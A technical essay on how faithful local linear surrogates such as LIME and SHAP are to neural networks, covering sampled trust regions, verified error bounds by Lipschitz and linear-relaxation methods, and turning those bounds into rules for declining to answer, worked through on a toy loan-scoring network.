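Text and images have far more features than a loan application, and their surrogates usually take yes-or-no features. *SPEX* (2025) reports LIME's $R^2$ for DistilBERT, a small language network used to judge film reviews. It fell steadily from 0.83 for reviews of 8 to 15 words to 0.59 for reviews of more than 1,000 words. A surrogate that also includes combinations of words scored 1.00 on the shortest reviews and 0.71 on the longest. For Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model that answers questions about a passage, LIME's $R^2$ was only 0.29 to 0.53, depending on the task and the length.

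These tests are only loosely local, because they hide words at random and a typical test input is a review with half its words missing. Hiding far fewer words might give a better score.

More samples do not close the gap. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison that included CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and hid image patches as well as words. As they added samples, the linear surrogate stopped improving, while the one that included combinations of inputs kept improving.

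The numbers are lower still for commercial chatbots, but harder to interpret. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) asked four models, none of them current, to classify a text and list the factors behind the answer, with a weight for each. They then altered the weights slightly, asked again, and fitted a linear surrogate to the returned probabilities. The average $R^2$ was between 0.16 and 0.42, and word-based LIME surrogates had a similar range.

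$R^2$ is low partly because the model's output barely changes around some inputs. With GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, $R^2$ was 0.59 where the model was unsure and 0.39 where it was nearly certain and its answer hardly moved. Chatbots can also give different probabilities for the same question, and no surrogate can predict that variation. Surrogates with similarly low $R^2$ can differ greatly in usefulness. When Chen and colleagues tested their surrogates on rewritten reviews, the one for Mistral Large had a squared error of only 0.009, although its $R^2$ had been 0.30. The word-based LIME surrogates had similar $R^2$ values but squared errors of 0.36 to 0.72, worse than always predicting a probability of 0.5.

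Some recent work requires a surrogate to be faithful before interpreting it. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) applies this requirement to global surrogates for a network that grades essays. A random forest reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in the grades, more than small linear combinations of features could. For images, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) computes a separate fidelity score for each picture and interprets each LIME explanation in light of that score. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) treats an explanation with a local $R^2$ near zero as unreliable.

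### From an average to one applicant

A separate score for each input is a clear improvement on a dataset average. The 0.87 for Ames housing is averaged over the neighbours of each house and then over the houses, so a particular house may have a much worse surrogate.

For the applicant's own case, the bank needs no average. It can run the network once on $x_0$ and compare the result with $g(x_0)$. The average matters for her neighbours, the slightly different applications that an explanation also covers, and there it limits how many large errors there can be. If the mean squared disagreement is $D$, then

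$$P\big(|g(X)-f(X)| \ge t\big) \le \frac{D}{t^2}$$

With Burger's overall figure of 0.0536, at most 21% of the neighbours can have probabilities that differ by 0.5 or more.

The inequality doesn't show where those neighbours are, and they may be the ones most like her. In Burger's experiment, the inner region held 4.3% of the samples, and a squared difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. A surrogate with that maximum error throughout the inner region and no error elsewhere would score 0.043, which is better than the surrogates Burger measured.

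More test samples near $x_0$ would expose a failure that large. But a formal proof covers every input in the neighbourhood, so a single exception would invalidate it. To apply a proof about the surrogate to the network, the bank needs an upper bound on the difference between them, which can't be derived from an average.

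## Finding where the surrogate can be trusted

Let $E(r)$ be the largest difference between surrogate and network anywhere in a box of half-width $r$ around the applicant:

$$E(r) = \max_{x \text{ in the box}} |f(x) - g(x)|$$

An error bound is a number that $E(r)$ cannot exceed. If the bound is small enough for the bank's purposes, the box is a trust region.

For the three-feature network with one bend, $E(r)$ takes one line of arithmetic. The tangent at $x_0$ is exact before the bend and overstates the score by $3(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ after it. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is 0.8 at $x_0$ and at most $0.8 + 2r$ in the box, so

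$$E(r) = 3\max(0,\; 2r - 0.2)$$

A real network has too many bends for this. An analyst can instead sample inputs to search for the one with the largest error, which only requires running the network, or prove a bound on the error, which usually requires access to the network's weights.

### Searching for the largest good box

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar et al., 2024) describes Ecertify, a sampling method that looks for the largest box around $x_0$ in which fidelity stays at or above a threshold $\theta$. Fidelity at a single input $x$ is $1 - |f(x) - g(x)|$, so a threshold of 0.75 lets $f$ and $g$ differ by at most 0.25.

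Suppose the analyst of the three-feature network tolerates a gap of 0.3. The right answer is then a half-width of 0.15, and the search could go like this:

1. Sample a box of half-width 0.1. No gap exceeds 0.3, so the box passes.
2. Double the half-width to 0.2 and sample only the shell between the two boxes, because the inner one has already passed.
3. Suppose the worst input in the shell is 0.17 above $x_0$ in the first feature, 0.15 above in the second and 0.05 below in the third. The gap there is 0.36, so the larger box fails.
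4. Take the smallest of these distances that exceeds 0.1, which is 0.15, as a ceiling for the rest of the search. Try 0.125, halfway between the last success and the ceiling.
5. Continue for a fixed number of steps (ten in the experiments) and return the largest box that passed.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried three strategies for sampling each box with at most $Q$ runs of the network. The uniform strategy scatters the samples evenly. The incremental strategy picks a few random centers and samples a small cloud around each, then repeats this with twice as many centers and half as many samples per cloud. The adaptive strategy also begins with random centers, but it repeatedly drops the half whose clouds look safest and samples more densely around the others. It stops when it finds a failing input or has only one center left.

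A box that contains even one failing input cannot be a trust region. Finding no failures in a sample is weaker evidence, because the sample may have missed them. In step 2, for example, inputs with a gap above 0.3 fill about 3.6% of the shell. A hundred uniform samples would miss all of them about 3% of the time, and ten would miss them all about 70% of the time.

The probability bound for uniform sampling generalizes this calculation. Let $m$ be the true lowest fidelity in the region, $\hat m$ the lowest that the search found, and $F(m + \varepsilon)$ the share of the region with fidelity no higher than $m + \varepsilon$. Then

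$$P(\hat m - m \le \varepsilon) \;\ge\; 1 - \exp\big(-Q\,F(m+\varepsilon)\big)$$

The other two strategies have bounds of the same form, but with the share measured inside the cloud around the best center. If that center is close to the worst input, the share can be much larger than in the whole region, so fewer samples are enough.

Both $F$ and $m$ are unknown, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate the distribution by fitting a smooth curve to the sampled fidelities and substitute either $\hat m$ or $\theta$ for $m$. If the samples miss a small region of bad inputs, the curve misses it too, and the estimated probability can be close to 1 even when the box is unsafe.

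### A test with a known answer

To check the search, Dhurandhar and colleagues built a function that, near the origin, is the sum of its $d$ inputs. They explained it at the origin with a surrogate whose slopes were 0.75 instead of 1. The gap between the function and the surrogate is therefore $0.25\,|x_1 + \dots + x_d|$, which is largest in the corner where every feature is at its limit. With a threshold of 0.75, the true half-width is $1/d$.

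The table gives the average half-width over ten runs, with 10,000 queries per box. The last column gives results for an existing optimization program that actively searches for the worst input.

| Features | True half-width | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
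| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 | 0.000091 | 0.000094 | 0.000093 |

The sampling strategies were also much faster. With 10,000 features, they took between five seconds and two minutes, while the optimizer took 73 minutes. Some averages were too large, such as the adaptive strategy's 0.142 with ten features and ten queries. This means at least one run accepted a box it should have rejected.

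These results are better than random sampling should be able to achieve. With 100 features and a half-width of 0.02, twice the correct value, fidelity in the worst corner is only 0.5. But in a random input the positive and negative features mostly cancel, so a typical gap is about 0.03. A uniform sample then has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling below the threshold, so ten thousand samples would not reveal that the box is too large.

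The close match probably comes from the ceiling in step 4. If the search starts with a half-width of 1, it quickly finds a failing input and takes that input's smallest coordinate as the ceiling. The smallest of $d$ random numbers between 0 and 1 is about $1/d$ on average, which is also the correct half-width in this test. Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried the largest coordinate and the average coordinate as the ceiling, and both choices made the search overestimate the half-width in high dimensions. They repeated the main test with other slopes and thresholds, but the correct half-width was still $1/d$ each time, so the repeats can't rule out a coincidence.

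The estimated probabilities are doubtful for the same reason. For uniform sampling with 100 features and 1,000 queries, the estimated lower bound on the probability of being within 0.01 of the true minimum was 1.000, even though the average half-width in that test, 0.011, was too large. For the same case, Dhurandhar and colleagues also calculated a bound from extreme value theory, the statistics of minima and maxima, and got only 0.08, which is more believable.

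### LIME and SHAP boxes on real data

Dhurandhar and colleagues then applied Ecertify to five inputs from each of four datasets. For the two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR10, the models were deep networks. The other two datasets were tables. HELOC has 23 features describing applicants for home-equity credit, and Arrhythmia has 195 features from heart patients. The models for the tables were boosted trees, so only the image results are about surrogates of networks.

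LIME surrogates typically had much larger trust regions than surrogates from SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its features. SHAP usually matches the model exactly at $x_0$ but becomes inaccurate sooner as the inputs move away, while LIME gives up some accuracy at $x_0$ for a better fit over a wider area. For one HELOC applicant, LIME's fidelity at $x_0$ was 0.87, above the threshold of 0.75, and its trust region was larger than SHAP's. For another, LIME's fidelity at $x_0$ was below the threshold, so it had no trust region, while SHAP had one.

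A bank with a stricter threshold might therefore choose SHAP, and one that wants an explanation to cover more neighbours might choose LIME. The comparison is least reliable for ImageNet, because Dhurandhar and colleagues fitted each LIME surrogate there to ten altered copies of the picture to save time, which is far too few for a stable fit.

The search strategies mostly agreed on the half-widths for real data. This suggests that they didn't miss obvious failures of the surrogate, but because they all rely on sampling, they can all miss the same small region where it is inaccurate.

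The HELOC experiment also showed that a trust region contains few real people. Dhurandhar and colleagues wanted to reuse one applicant's explanation for others inside the same box. They counted someone as inside if the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest were within the limits. On that loose definition, they could cover the dataset with about a tenth as many explanations. When they required 80%, the boxes covered almost nobody else. Explanations for people who counted as inside were only somewhat more similar to the original than those for people outside, sharing 85% of the top five features compared with 77%.

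### What later sampling work added

A sample can support a firm guarantee if the guarantee is about a share of the box instead of its worst point. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a classical result of this kind. To be confident with probability $\psi$ that at least a share $R$ of the box stays within the most extreme value sampled, an analyst needs

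$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\psi)}{\ln R}$$

uniform samples. For 99% confidence about 99% of the box, 459 are enough, whatever the network and however many features it has. The remaining 1% is unprotected, and as Marzari and colleagues point out, the result puts no limit on how bad the exceptions are. In the 100-feature test above, this guarantee would hold for a box twice the correct size.

The bank can sample wherever it likes, but customers or a regulator may see only the decisions and explanations for people drawn from the general population. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study this case in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. To check a surrogate, these auditors need several people who fall inside its region. The paper proves that the number of cases required grows as the regions shrink, and with many features the regions are often exponentially small. It concludes that an effective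 auditor would need more access to the model.

Most later guarantees cover other properties. Koriche and colleagues bound the relevance error only on average, by $(1 + e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the average squared disagreement, where $k$ is the number of features used and $\sigma$ controls how tightly the samples cluster around $x_0$. With five features, the factor is 32 if the samples spread evenly over all inputs and about 1.3 at $\sigma = 3$. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies that the pixels marked as important stay the same when the image changes slightly, which doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right about the network.

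In August 2026, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* stated that certification of explanations "barely exists", while the tools for certifying predictions are mature. It proposed certifying a minimum faithfulness and a maximum instability under various operating conditions. These certificates are also statistical, so a proof that covers every input in a box is still needed.

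### Bounding the error by steepness

The simplest proof uses the fact that two functions can't move apart faster than their slopes allow. Draw a straight line from $x_0$ to any other input in the box. At each point $z$ on the line, the difference $f - g$ changes according to the difference in slopes, $\nabla f(z) - w$, where $w$ is the surrogate's list of weights. No feature changes by more than $r$ along the way, so

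$$|f(x) - g(x)| \;\le\; |f(x_0) - g(x_0)| + r \cdot \max_{z}\lVert \nabla f(z) - w \rVert_1$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the entries' absolute values. This is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how steep a function can be.

In the three-feature example, the first term is zero because the tangent matches the network at $x_0$. Past the bend, the slopes differ by 3 in the first feature, 3 in the second and 0 in the third, which gives a bound of $6r$. At $r = 0.2$, the bound is 1.2 and the true worst error is 0.6. The bound is too large because it applies the largest slope difference to the whole line, even though the slopes are identical before the bend.

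Dhurandhar and colleagues use a cruder version to give Ecertify a head start. They add the network's maximum steepness $L$ to the surrogate's own:

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le (\lVert w \rVert + L)\,\lVert x - x_0 \rVert$$

With a tolerance of 0.3, this guarantees a box of half-width 0.035 in the example, less than a quarter of the true half-width of 0.15. Adding the slopes of the surrogate and the network ignores their similarity, which is most of what makes a surrogate good. The formula would still allow for an error even if the network were exactly linear and the surrogate a perfect copy.

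Either version needs an upper limit on the deep network's steepness, and a tight one is hard to calculate. Multiplying the maximum steepness of each layer usually gives an enormous number. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gets smaller values by working out which inputs each unit can receive within a given region and allowing only the slopes that can occur there, which suits a local surrogate. If the analyst can show that no ReLU unit switches inside the box, the slope difference for the tangent is zero, and so is the bound.

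### Enclosing the network between two linear functions

Linear relaxation tracks the network's individual units. Verification researchers developed it to prove that small changes to an input can't alter a network's decision. Its best-known version is CROWN. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the equations compactly.

The method starts with a range for the number $z$ that each unit receives, from $l$ to $u$, valid for every input in the box. As *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) explains, a ReLU unit then falls into one of three cases. It is always on if $l \ge 0$ and always off if $u \le 0$, and both cases are exactly linear. If the range includes both signs, the unit is unstable, and two straight lines enclose its output:

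$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

CROWN then works backwards from the output. To find a lower limit on the score, it replaces each unstable unit with its lower line if the unit raises the score and its upper line if the unit reduces it. It repeats this layer by layer until only the input features remain. For an upper limit, it swaps the two lines. This gives two linear functions that bound the network's score from below and above everywhere in the box. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), this backward pass takes about as long as computing the network's slopes.

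Subtracting the surrogate is easy at this point, because a linear function minus a linear function is linear. If the upper function is $p \cdot x + q$ and the surrogate is $w \cdot x + b$, then everywhere in the box

$$f(x) - g(x) \;\le\; (p - w)\cdot x_0 + (q - b) + r\,\lVert p - w \rVert_1$$

The lower function gives a matching limit on the other side, and the larger of the two in size is the error bound.

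In the three-feature network at $r = 0.2$, the single unit receives between −0.6 and 0.2, so it is unstable. Its upper line is $0.25(z + 0.6)$, and setting $\alpha$ to 0 makes its lower line zero. The unit reduces the score, so the network lies between

$$1.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 - x_3 - 0.15 \quad\text{and}\quad 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 0.45$$

The upper function is the tangent, so the surrogate is never below the score. Subtracting the tangent from the lower function leaves $-0.75(x_1 + x_2 - 0.4)$, which is −0.6 at the worst corner, so the bound of 0.6 is exact.

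The order of the steps matters. An analyst could instead find the ranges of the network's and the surrogate's scores first, then subtract one from the other. At $r = 0.2$, the surrogate's highest score is 1.45 and the network's lowest is −0.15, so this method gives a bound of 1.6, even though the two scores occur at opposite corners of the box.

| Half-width $r$ | Share of box past the bend | True worst error | Linear relaxation of $f - g$ | Lipschitz bound ($6r$) | Subtracting separate ranges |
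|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.15 | 6% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 22% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

At $r = 0.3$, the surrogate is exact in more than three quarters of the box, but elsewhere its error can reach almost twice the score at $x_0$, which is 0.65.

### Why the bounds loosen

Linear relaxation is exact here only because the network has one unit. Marzari and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. Over a box of half-width 2, its true output ranges from −33 to 18.9. CROWN gives −42 to 24.3, and the simpler method of passing ranges forward layer by layer gives −56 to 32. The tangent at the center of the box is $x_1 + 6x_2$. The tangent's worst error over the box is 44, and the CROWN functions give a bound of 62.

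Part of the excess comes from the gap between the two lines around each unstable unit. A bigger box moves $l$ and $u$ apart, which widens the gap, and also makes more units unstable. In a box of half-width 0.15 around the same center, none of the four hidden units can switch, so the relaxation is exact and the error bound is zero.

The problem gets worse with depth. The lines around the first layer's units allow some outputs that can't occur, which makes the ranges for the second layer too wide and its lines further apart. The method also handles each unit separately, so it may combine the worst cases of two units even if no single input produces both, just as subtracting separate ranges does. With hundreds of units in each layer, the final bound can be too loose to be useful, even for a box in which the surrogate is accurate.

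Choosing better lines tightens the bounds somewhat. Marzari and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at zero to keep their example simple, whereas *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes tuning it for each unit to tighten the final bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that CROWN is a quick approximate solution to a larger optimization problem, in which every layer is relaxed separately. Solving that problem fully gives tighter bounds but takes more computation, and it doesn't remove the looseness caused by the relaxation itself.

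Another approach is to track the difference between two models layer by layer instead of comparing only their outputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) does this for pairs of ReLU networks. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) reports that this method gives tighter bounds than standard verifiers when the two networks have the same structure and similar weights, and extends it to pairs with different activation functions. A fitted surrogate has no layers to compare, but a tangent is the same network with its units fixed on or off, so the method might be adapted to tangents.

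### Splitting the box

Dividing the problem can remove the remaining looseness. If the bound for a box is too large, the analyst splits the box in two, or splits an unstable unit into its on and off cases, and calculates new bounds for each part. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) notes that modern exact verifiers combine this kind of search with CROWN's bounds. For a ReLU network, the search eventually reaches a definite answer, but the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the number of parts grows exponentially.

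For very small networks, every piece can be checked. *Rethinking Neural-based Matrix Inversion* (2025) did this for a network with four inputs and eight hidden units, solving a linear program in each piece to find the largest gap between the network and a linear function. The maximum number of on-off patterns doubles with each added unit, from 256 for eight units to $2^{200}$ for 200, although a small box contains only some of them.

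The closest thing to a working system comes from control engineering. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) start with known equations of motion and try to prove that a network matches them to within $\varepsilon$. In each small box, they replace the equations with their tangent plus an allowance for curvature, then use a verifier to search for an input where the network strays too far from this approximation. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the box is finished. If it finds one, they check it against the true equations. The network may really fail there, or the allowance may be too large, in which case they split the box and try again.

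A surrogate needs the central step, which compares a network with a linear function over a box. The comparison should be easier for a surrogate because $g$ is already linear and needs no allowance for curvature. Mathiesen and colleagues handled systems with up to seven dimensions, enough for a short loan application but not for an image. They also note that $\varepsilon$ could vary from box to box, which would help set rejection thresholds.

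A successful proof establishes that the box is a trust region, but the surrogate may still be accurate when the proof fails. Sampling can only rule a box out, by finding a point where the surrogate is too inaccurate. An analyst could therefore run Ecertify's doubling and halving search with a verifier to find a half-width that is definitely safe, and with samples to find one that is definitely too large. *LEVIS* (2024) searches for the largest region in which a network's outputs provably meet a requirement, though it doesn't compare the network with a surrogate. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) uses verified bounds to explain the network directly.

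Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had proposed the same worst-case comparison for a broader purpose. They look for the maximum deviation between a model and a trusted reference over all inputs the model might receive. They can calculate it exactly and efficiently for decision trees and for linear and additive models, but they left neural networks and local surrogates to future work. They consider the input where the maximum occurs equally important because an expert can examine it and decide whether the disagreement matters.

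They also define the set of inputs more carefully than a plain box does. Their set includes improbable cases, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, but excludes impossible ones. A box around a loan applicant can include people with negative capital gains, like most of the noisy copies in Burger's census experiment, and a single one could determine the entire error bound. Cutting the box off at zero easily removes these cases, but combinations of values that are possible separately and not together, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, are harder to exclude.

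## Turning the error bound into a rule for declining

An error bound limits how far the surrogate's score can be from the network's score. The bank also needs to know whether the two models reach the same decision, so it must turn the bound into thresholds. The standard way of setting thresholds doesn't use an error bound.

### Chow's criterion

Fernandes and Rocha, like Rocha Filho and colleagues before them, choose $t_-$ and $t_+$ to minimize

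$$\hat R = E + w_r R$$

Here $R$ is the share of training cases that the classifier declines, $E$ is its error rate on the cases it classifies, and $w_r$ is the penalty for declining. Rocha Filho and colleagues search for the minimum by brute force. They take the highest and lowest scores in the training data, try 1%, 2% and so on up to 100% of both as thresholds, and keep the best of the hundred pairs.

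Both papers credit this criterion to Chow, but his version is slightly different. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes it, the classifier receives a fixed penalty for each case it declines and the usual penalty for each mistake, averaged over all cases. The best policy is to decline whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds the penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class form. With a penalty of $c$ for declining, the classifier answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above $1-c$, "negative" if it is below $c$, and declines in between. The value of $c$ has to be less than 0.5, because guessing at random between the two classes gives an average penalty of 0.5.

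Counting errors only among the answered cases changes this rule. Some calculus shows that declining one more case lowers $\hat R$ when its chance of error exceeds

$$E + w_r(1-R)$$

Both papers use $w_r = 0.24$. With this value, a classifier that answers every case and errs on 25% of them should decline only cases with a chance of error above 0.49, and there are hardly any. If it already declines 60% of cases and errs on 8% of the rest, the limit falls to about 0.18, and many more cases qualify. The criterion can therefore have two very different good solutions, one that declines almost no cases and one that declines most of them.

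This may explain why the two papers report such different rates of declining on the Pima diabetes data. The logistic regression of Fernandes and Rocha declined about 1% of the test cases, while the support vector classifier of Rocha Filho and colleagues declined 60% and raised its accuracy from 77% to 92%. On those test figures, $\hat R$ is 0.25 for the first and 0.22 for the second. I can't be sure of the explanation, because the classifiers and data splits also differed, but a criterion this flat is a weak guide to how much a model should decline.

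Chow's own rule has a different weakness, which is that it needs correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. A linear surrogate may not even return probabilities. When Burger fitted LIME surrogates to a random forest's probabilities for people in the census data, about 18% of the surrogates' outputs on held-out people were below 0 or above 1.

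### Disagreement in place of error

All of these methods count errors against true labels. For a surrogate, $E$ should instead be the share of answered inputs on which $g$ and $f$ give different classes. The bank can check this on as many inputs as it likes by running the network.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons why a model errs on familiar kinds of input. The features may not determine the outcome, as when two people with identical applications repay differently, or the model may be too simple, as when a linear model has to follow a curved boundary. A surrogate of a deterministic network has only the second problem. It either agrees with the network on a given input or doesn't, so a "chance of disagreement" can only mean the fraction of inputs with the same surrogate score on which the two disagree.

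Declining inputs that score near zero works if the surrogate and the network disagree mostly on those inputs, but for the three-feature network they disagree at higher scores. In a box of half-width 0.35 around $x_0$, cut off where a feature would become negative, the tangent gets the class wrong only on inputs that it scores between 1.05 and 1.5, well above the 0.65 it gives $x_0$. A band around zero wide enough to avoid these mistakes would make the surrogate decline everything it scores up to 1.5, including $x_0$.

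Franc and colleagues prove that, for any fixed classifier, the best rule for declining puts a threshold on the chance of error at each input, and that the classifier's raw score need not track that chance. Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* that thresholds on a model's own score are usually suboptimal unless the model is already the best possible one.

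### Thresholds that guarantee the class

An error bound allows a stronger rule. Nobody appears to have published it for surrogates with a reject option, so what follows is reasoning from the definitions, illustrated on the made-up network. Suppose a verifier has proved that

$$a \le f(x) - g(x) \le b$$

for every input in the box. Then $f(x)$ is at least $g(x) + a$ and at most $g(x) + b$. If $g(x)$ is greater than $-a$, the network's score must be positive, and if $g(x)$ is less than $-b$, it must be negative. The thresholds are therefore

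$$t_+ = -a, \qquad t_- = -b$$

Whenever the surrogate answers for an input in the box, it gives the same class as the network. This guarantee holds without true labels or any assumption about how the inputs are distributed. The rule also corrects a constant bias. If the surrogate is always exactly 0.2 too high, $a$ and $b$ are both −0.2, both thresholds move to 0.2, and the rejection region shrinks to a single plane.

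In the three-feature example, the tangent is never below the network's score, so $b = 0$. At $r = 0.15$, the tangent can exceed the network's score by up to 0.3, so $a = -0.3$ and the surrogate declines when its own score is from 0 to 0.3. It answers at $x_0$, where the score is 0.65. The upper threshold rises as the box grows, reaching 0.65 at a half-width of about 0.208. In any larger box, the surrogate declines at $x_0$, the input it was built to explain.

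The table shows the effect of box size, with every input in the box counted equally. The last column compares the volume of answered inputs with the volume of the smallest box.

| Half-width $r$ | Declined scores | Share of box declined | Volume answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | only 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.125 | 0 to 0.15 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 0.15 | 0 to 0.3 | 5% | 3.2 |
| 0.175 | 0 to 0.45 | 23% | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 | 43% | 4.5 |

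A bigger box covers more neighbours, but the surrogate declines a growing share of them, including some that it answered in the smaller box. Near $r = 0.2$ the two effects almost cancel. The bank could choose the size with the largest answered volume, but the surrogate then comes close to declining $x_0$ itself. If the bank wants a clear answer for this applicant, it should choose a smaller box.

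A loose bound, like a large box, can make the surrogate decline. With the Lipschitz bound of $6r$, the surrogate declines at $x_0$ once the half-width reaches 0.108. With the bound from subtracting separate ranges, it declines at a half-width of 0.1, even though it matches the network exactly throughout that box. So part of any rejection region may come from the verifier's imprecision rather than from either model.

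### Declining in the wrong place

The rule does what it promises, but it doesn't mark the places where the surrogate is inaccurate. Consider two corners of the box with half-width 0.15:

- At (0.75, 0.35, 0.45), the surrogate's score is 0.95 and the network's is 0.65. The error of 0.3 is the largest in the box, and the surrogate answers.
- At (0.45, 0.05, 0.45), both scores are 0.05. The surrogate is exact, and it declines.

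In every box in the table, the surrogate is inaccurate only on inputs past the bend. These all have surrogate scores of at least 0.65, so the surrogate answers them and declines only inputs on which it is exact. The rejections prevent no mistakes, because the two models agree on the class in all five boxes. The thresholds apply the worst error in the box to every input, as if the largest error could occur where the score is lowest.

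A band in the score shows where an error of that size could change the class. That is enough if the bank only wants the surrogate's answers to match the network's, but an applicant may also use the weights. At the first corner, the tangent gives the first two features weights of 2 and 1, while the network's slopes there are −1 and −2. If those features were income and savings, the surrogate would correctly predict that the network approves her, but its weights would wrongly imply that more income or savings would raise her score.

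No pair of thresholds on the score would solve this in general. Hendrickx and colleagues note that using a single global threshold assumes a model's confidence is equally reliable everywhere. Where it isn't, they suggest local thresholds, which require more data and computation.

Splitting the box lets a surrogate use different thresholds in each part. If we cut the box of half-width 0.2 in two at $x_1 = 0.6$, the half with lower values of $x_1$ doesn't cross the bend, so the surrogate is exact there and can answer unless the score is 0. The other half keeps the rejection band from 0 to 0.6. The surrogate now declines about 6% of the whole box instead of 43%, but its rule is more complicated because the thresholds depend on the applicant's $x_1$.

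### Two linear functions instead of one

The verifier's intermediate results allow a better rule. Linear relaxation produces one linear function below the network and one above it, and the constants $a$ and $b$ give only the worst gap between each function and the surrogate. The bank could instead use the two functions directly, approving if the lower one is positive, refusing if the upper one is negative, and declining otherwise.

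At $r = 0.2$, the lower function is $1.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 - x_3 - 0.15$ and the upper one is the tangent. The lower function gives $x_0$ a score of 0.35, so the rule answers there, and it declines only about 2% of the box. The rejection region is a wedge between two planes that are no longer parallel. But the explanation is less simple, because the second feature has a weight of 0.25 in the lower function and 1 in the upper one. For an approval, the lower function guarantees the answer.

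*Budget Learning via Bracketing* (Gangrade, Acar and Saligrama, 2020) uses a close relative of this rule to let a phone classify easy inputs itself and send the rest to a large network in the cloud. The method trains two small classifiers on the large network's outputs. One is almost never positive when the network is negative, and the other is almost never negative when the network is positive. If the two agree, the phone uses their shared label, and if they differ, it sends the input to the cloud. On two-class versions of standard image tasks, the phone sent 20% to 40% of inputs to the cloud, and the combined system matched the network more than 98% of the time.

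They also prove that such a pair can express anything that a predictor with a separate yes-or-no gate can, and that the two classifiers can be trained independently. Their guarantee covers most inputs from a distribution, but not all, because no finite sample is enough to prove that one function always stays below another. Linear relaxation can prove this, though only for one box of inputs at a time and only with access to the network's weights.

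### Thresholds from a sample

If the bank can't prove a bound, it can estimate how large the disagreement usually is. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for turning past errors into guarantees about new cases, provides a standard way to do this. Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, set out the calculation for a different kind of error. Adapted to a surrogate, it would go like this:

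1. Fit the surrogate and fix the neighbourhood.
2. Draw $n$ fresh inputs from the neighbourhood and record $|f - g|$ for each.
3. Sort these values and take number $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom. Call it $\hat q$.
4. Decline if the surrogate's score is between $-\hat q$ and $\hat q$.

For a new input from the same distribution, the disagreement is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. An answer can contradict the network only if the disagreement exceeds $\hat q$, so contradictions occur for at most a share $\alpha$ of inputs. With 200 samples and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\hat q$ is the 191st smallest value. In the three-feature example at $r = 0.2$, $\hat q$ would be around 0.22, and the surrogate would decline about 7% of the box, compared with 43% under the proved bound.

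The method works for any network, but the probability is an average over the calibration sample and the new input, not a guarantee for a particular applicant. The method also requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if they are independent draws from one distribution. Real applicants are not uniform draws from a box, so calibration inputs drawn that way would not be exchangeable with them. Burger's warning that one surrogate can get different fidelity scores under different distributions also applies to $\hat q$.

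The limit of $\alpha$ also applies to all inputs, not only those the surrogate answers. If it declines half of them, up to a fraction $2\alpha$ of its answers could be wrong. In the example, all the inputs with a disagreement above $\hat q$ have high surrogate scores, so the surrogate answers them all and happens to give the right class each time.

Choosing the box after looking at the results can also raise the error rate. Habib and Shihab study networks that can stop at an early layer. They construct a case in which each of $L$ layers is wrong with probability $\alpha$, but picking the first layer with a definite answer is wrong with probability $L\alpha$. In their language experiments, layers calibrated separately for 90% coverage of the correct label achieved only 81% after this kind of selection. A bank that calibrates ten boxes and keeps whichever one gives the applicant an answer takes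 the same risk. The bank can avoid this by choosing the box with one sample and calibrating the thresholds with another.

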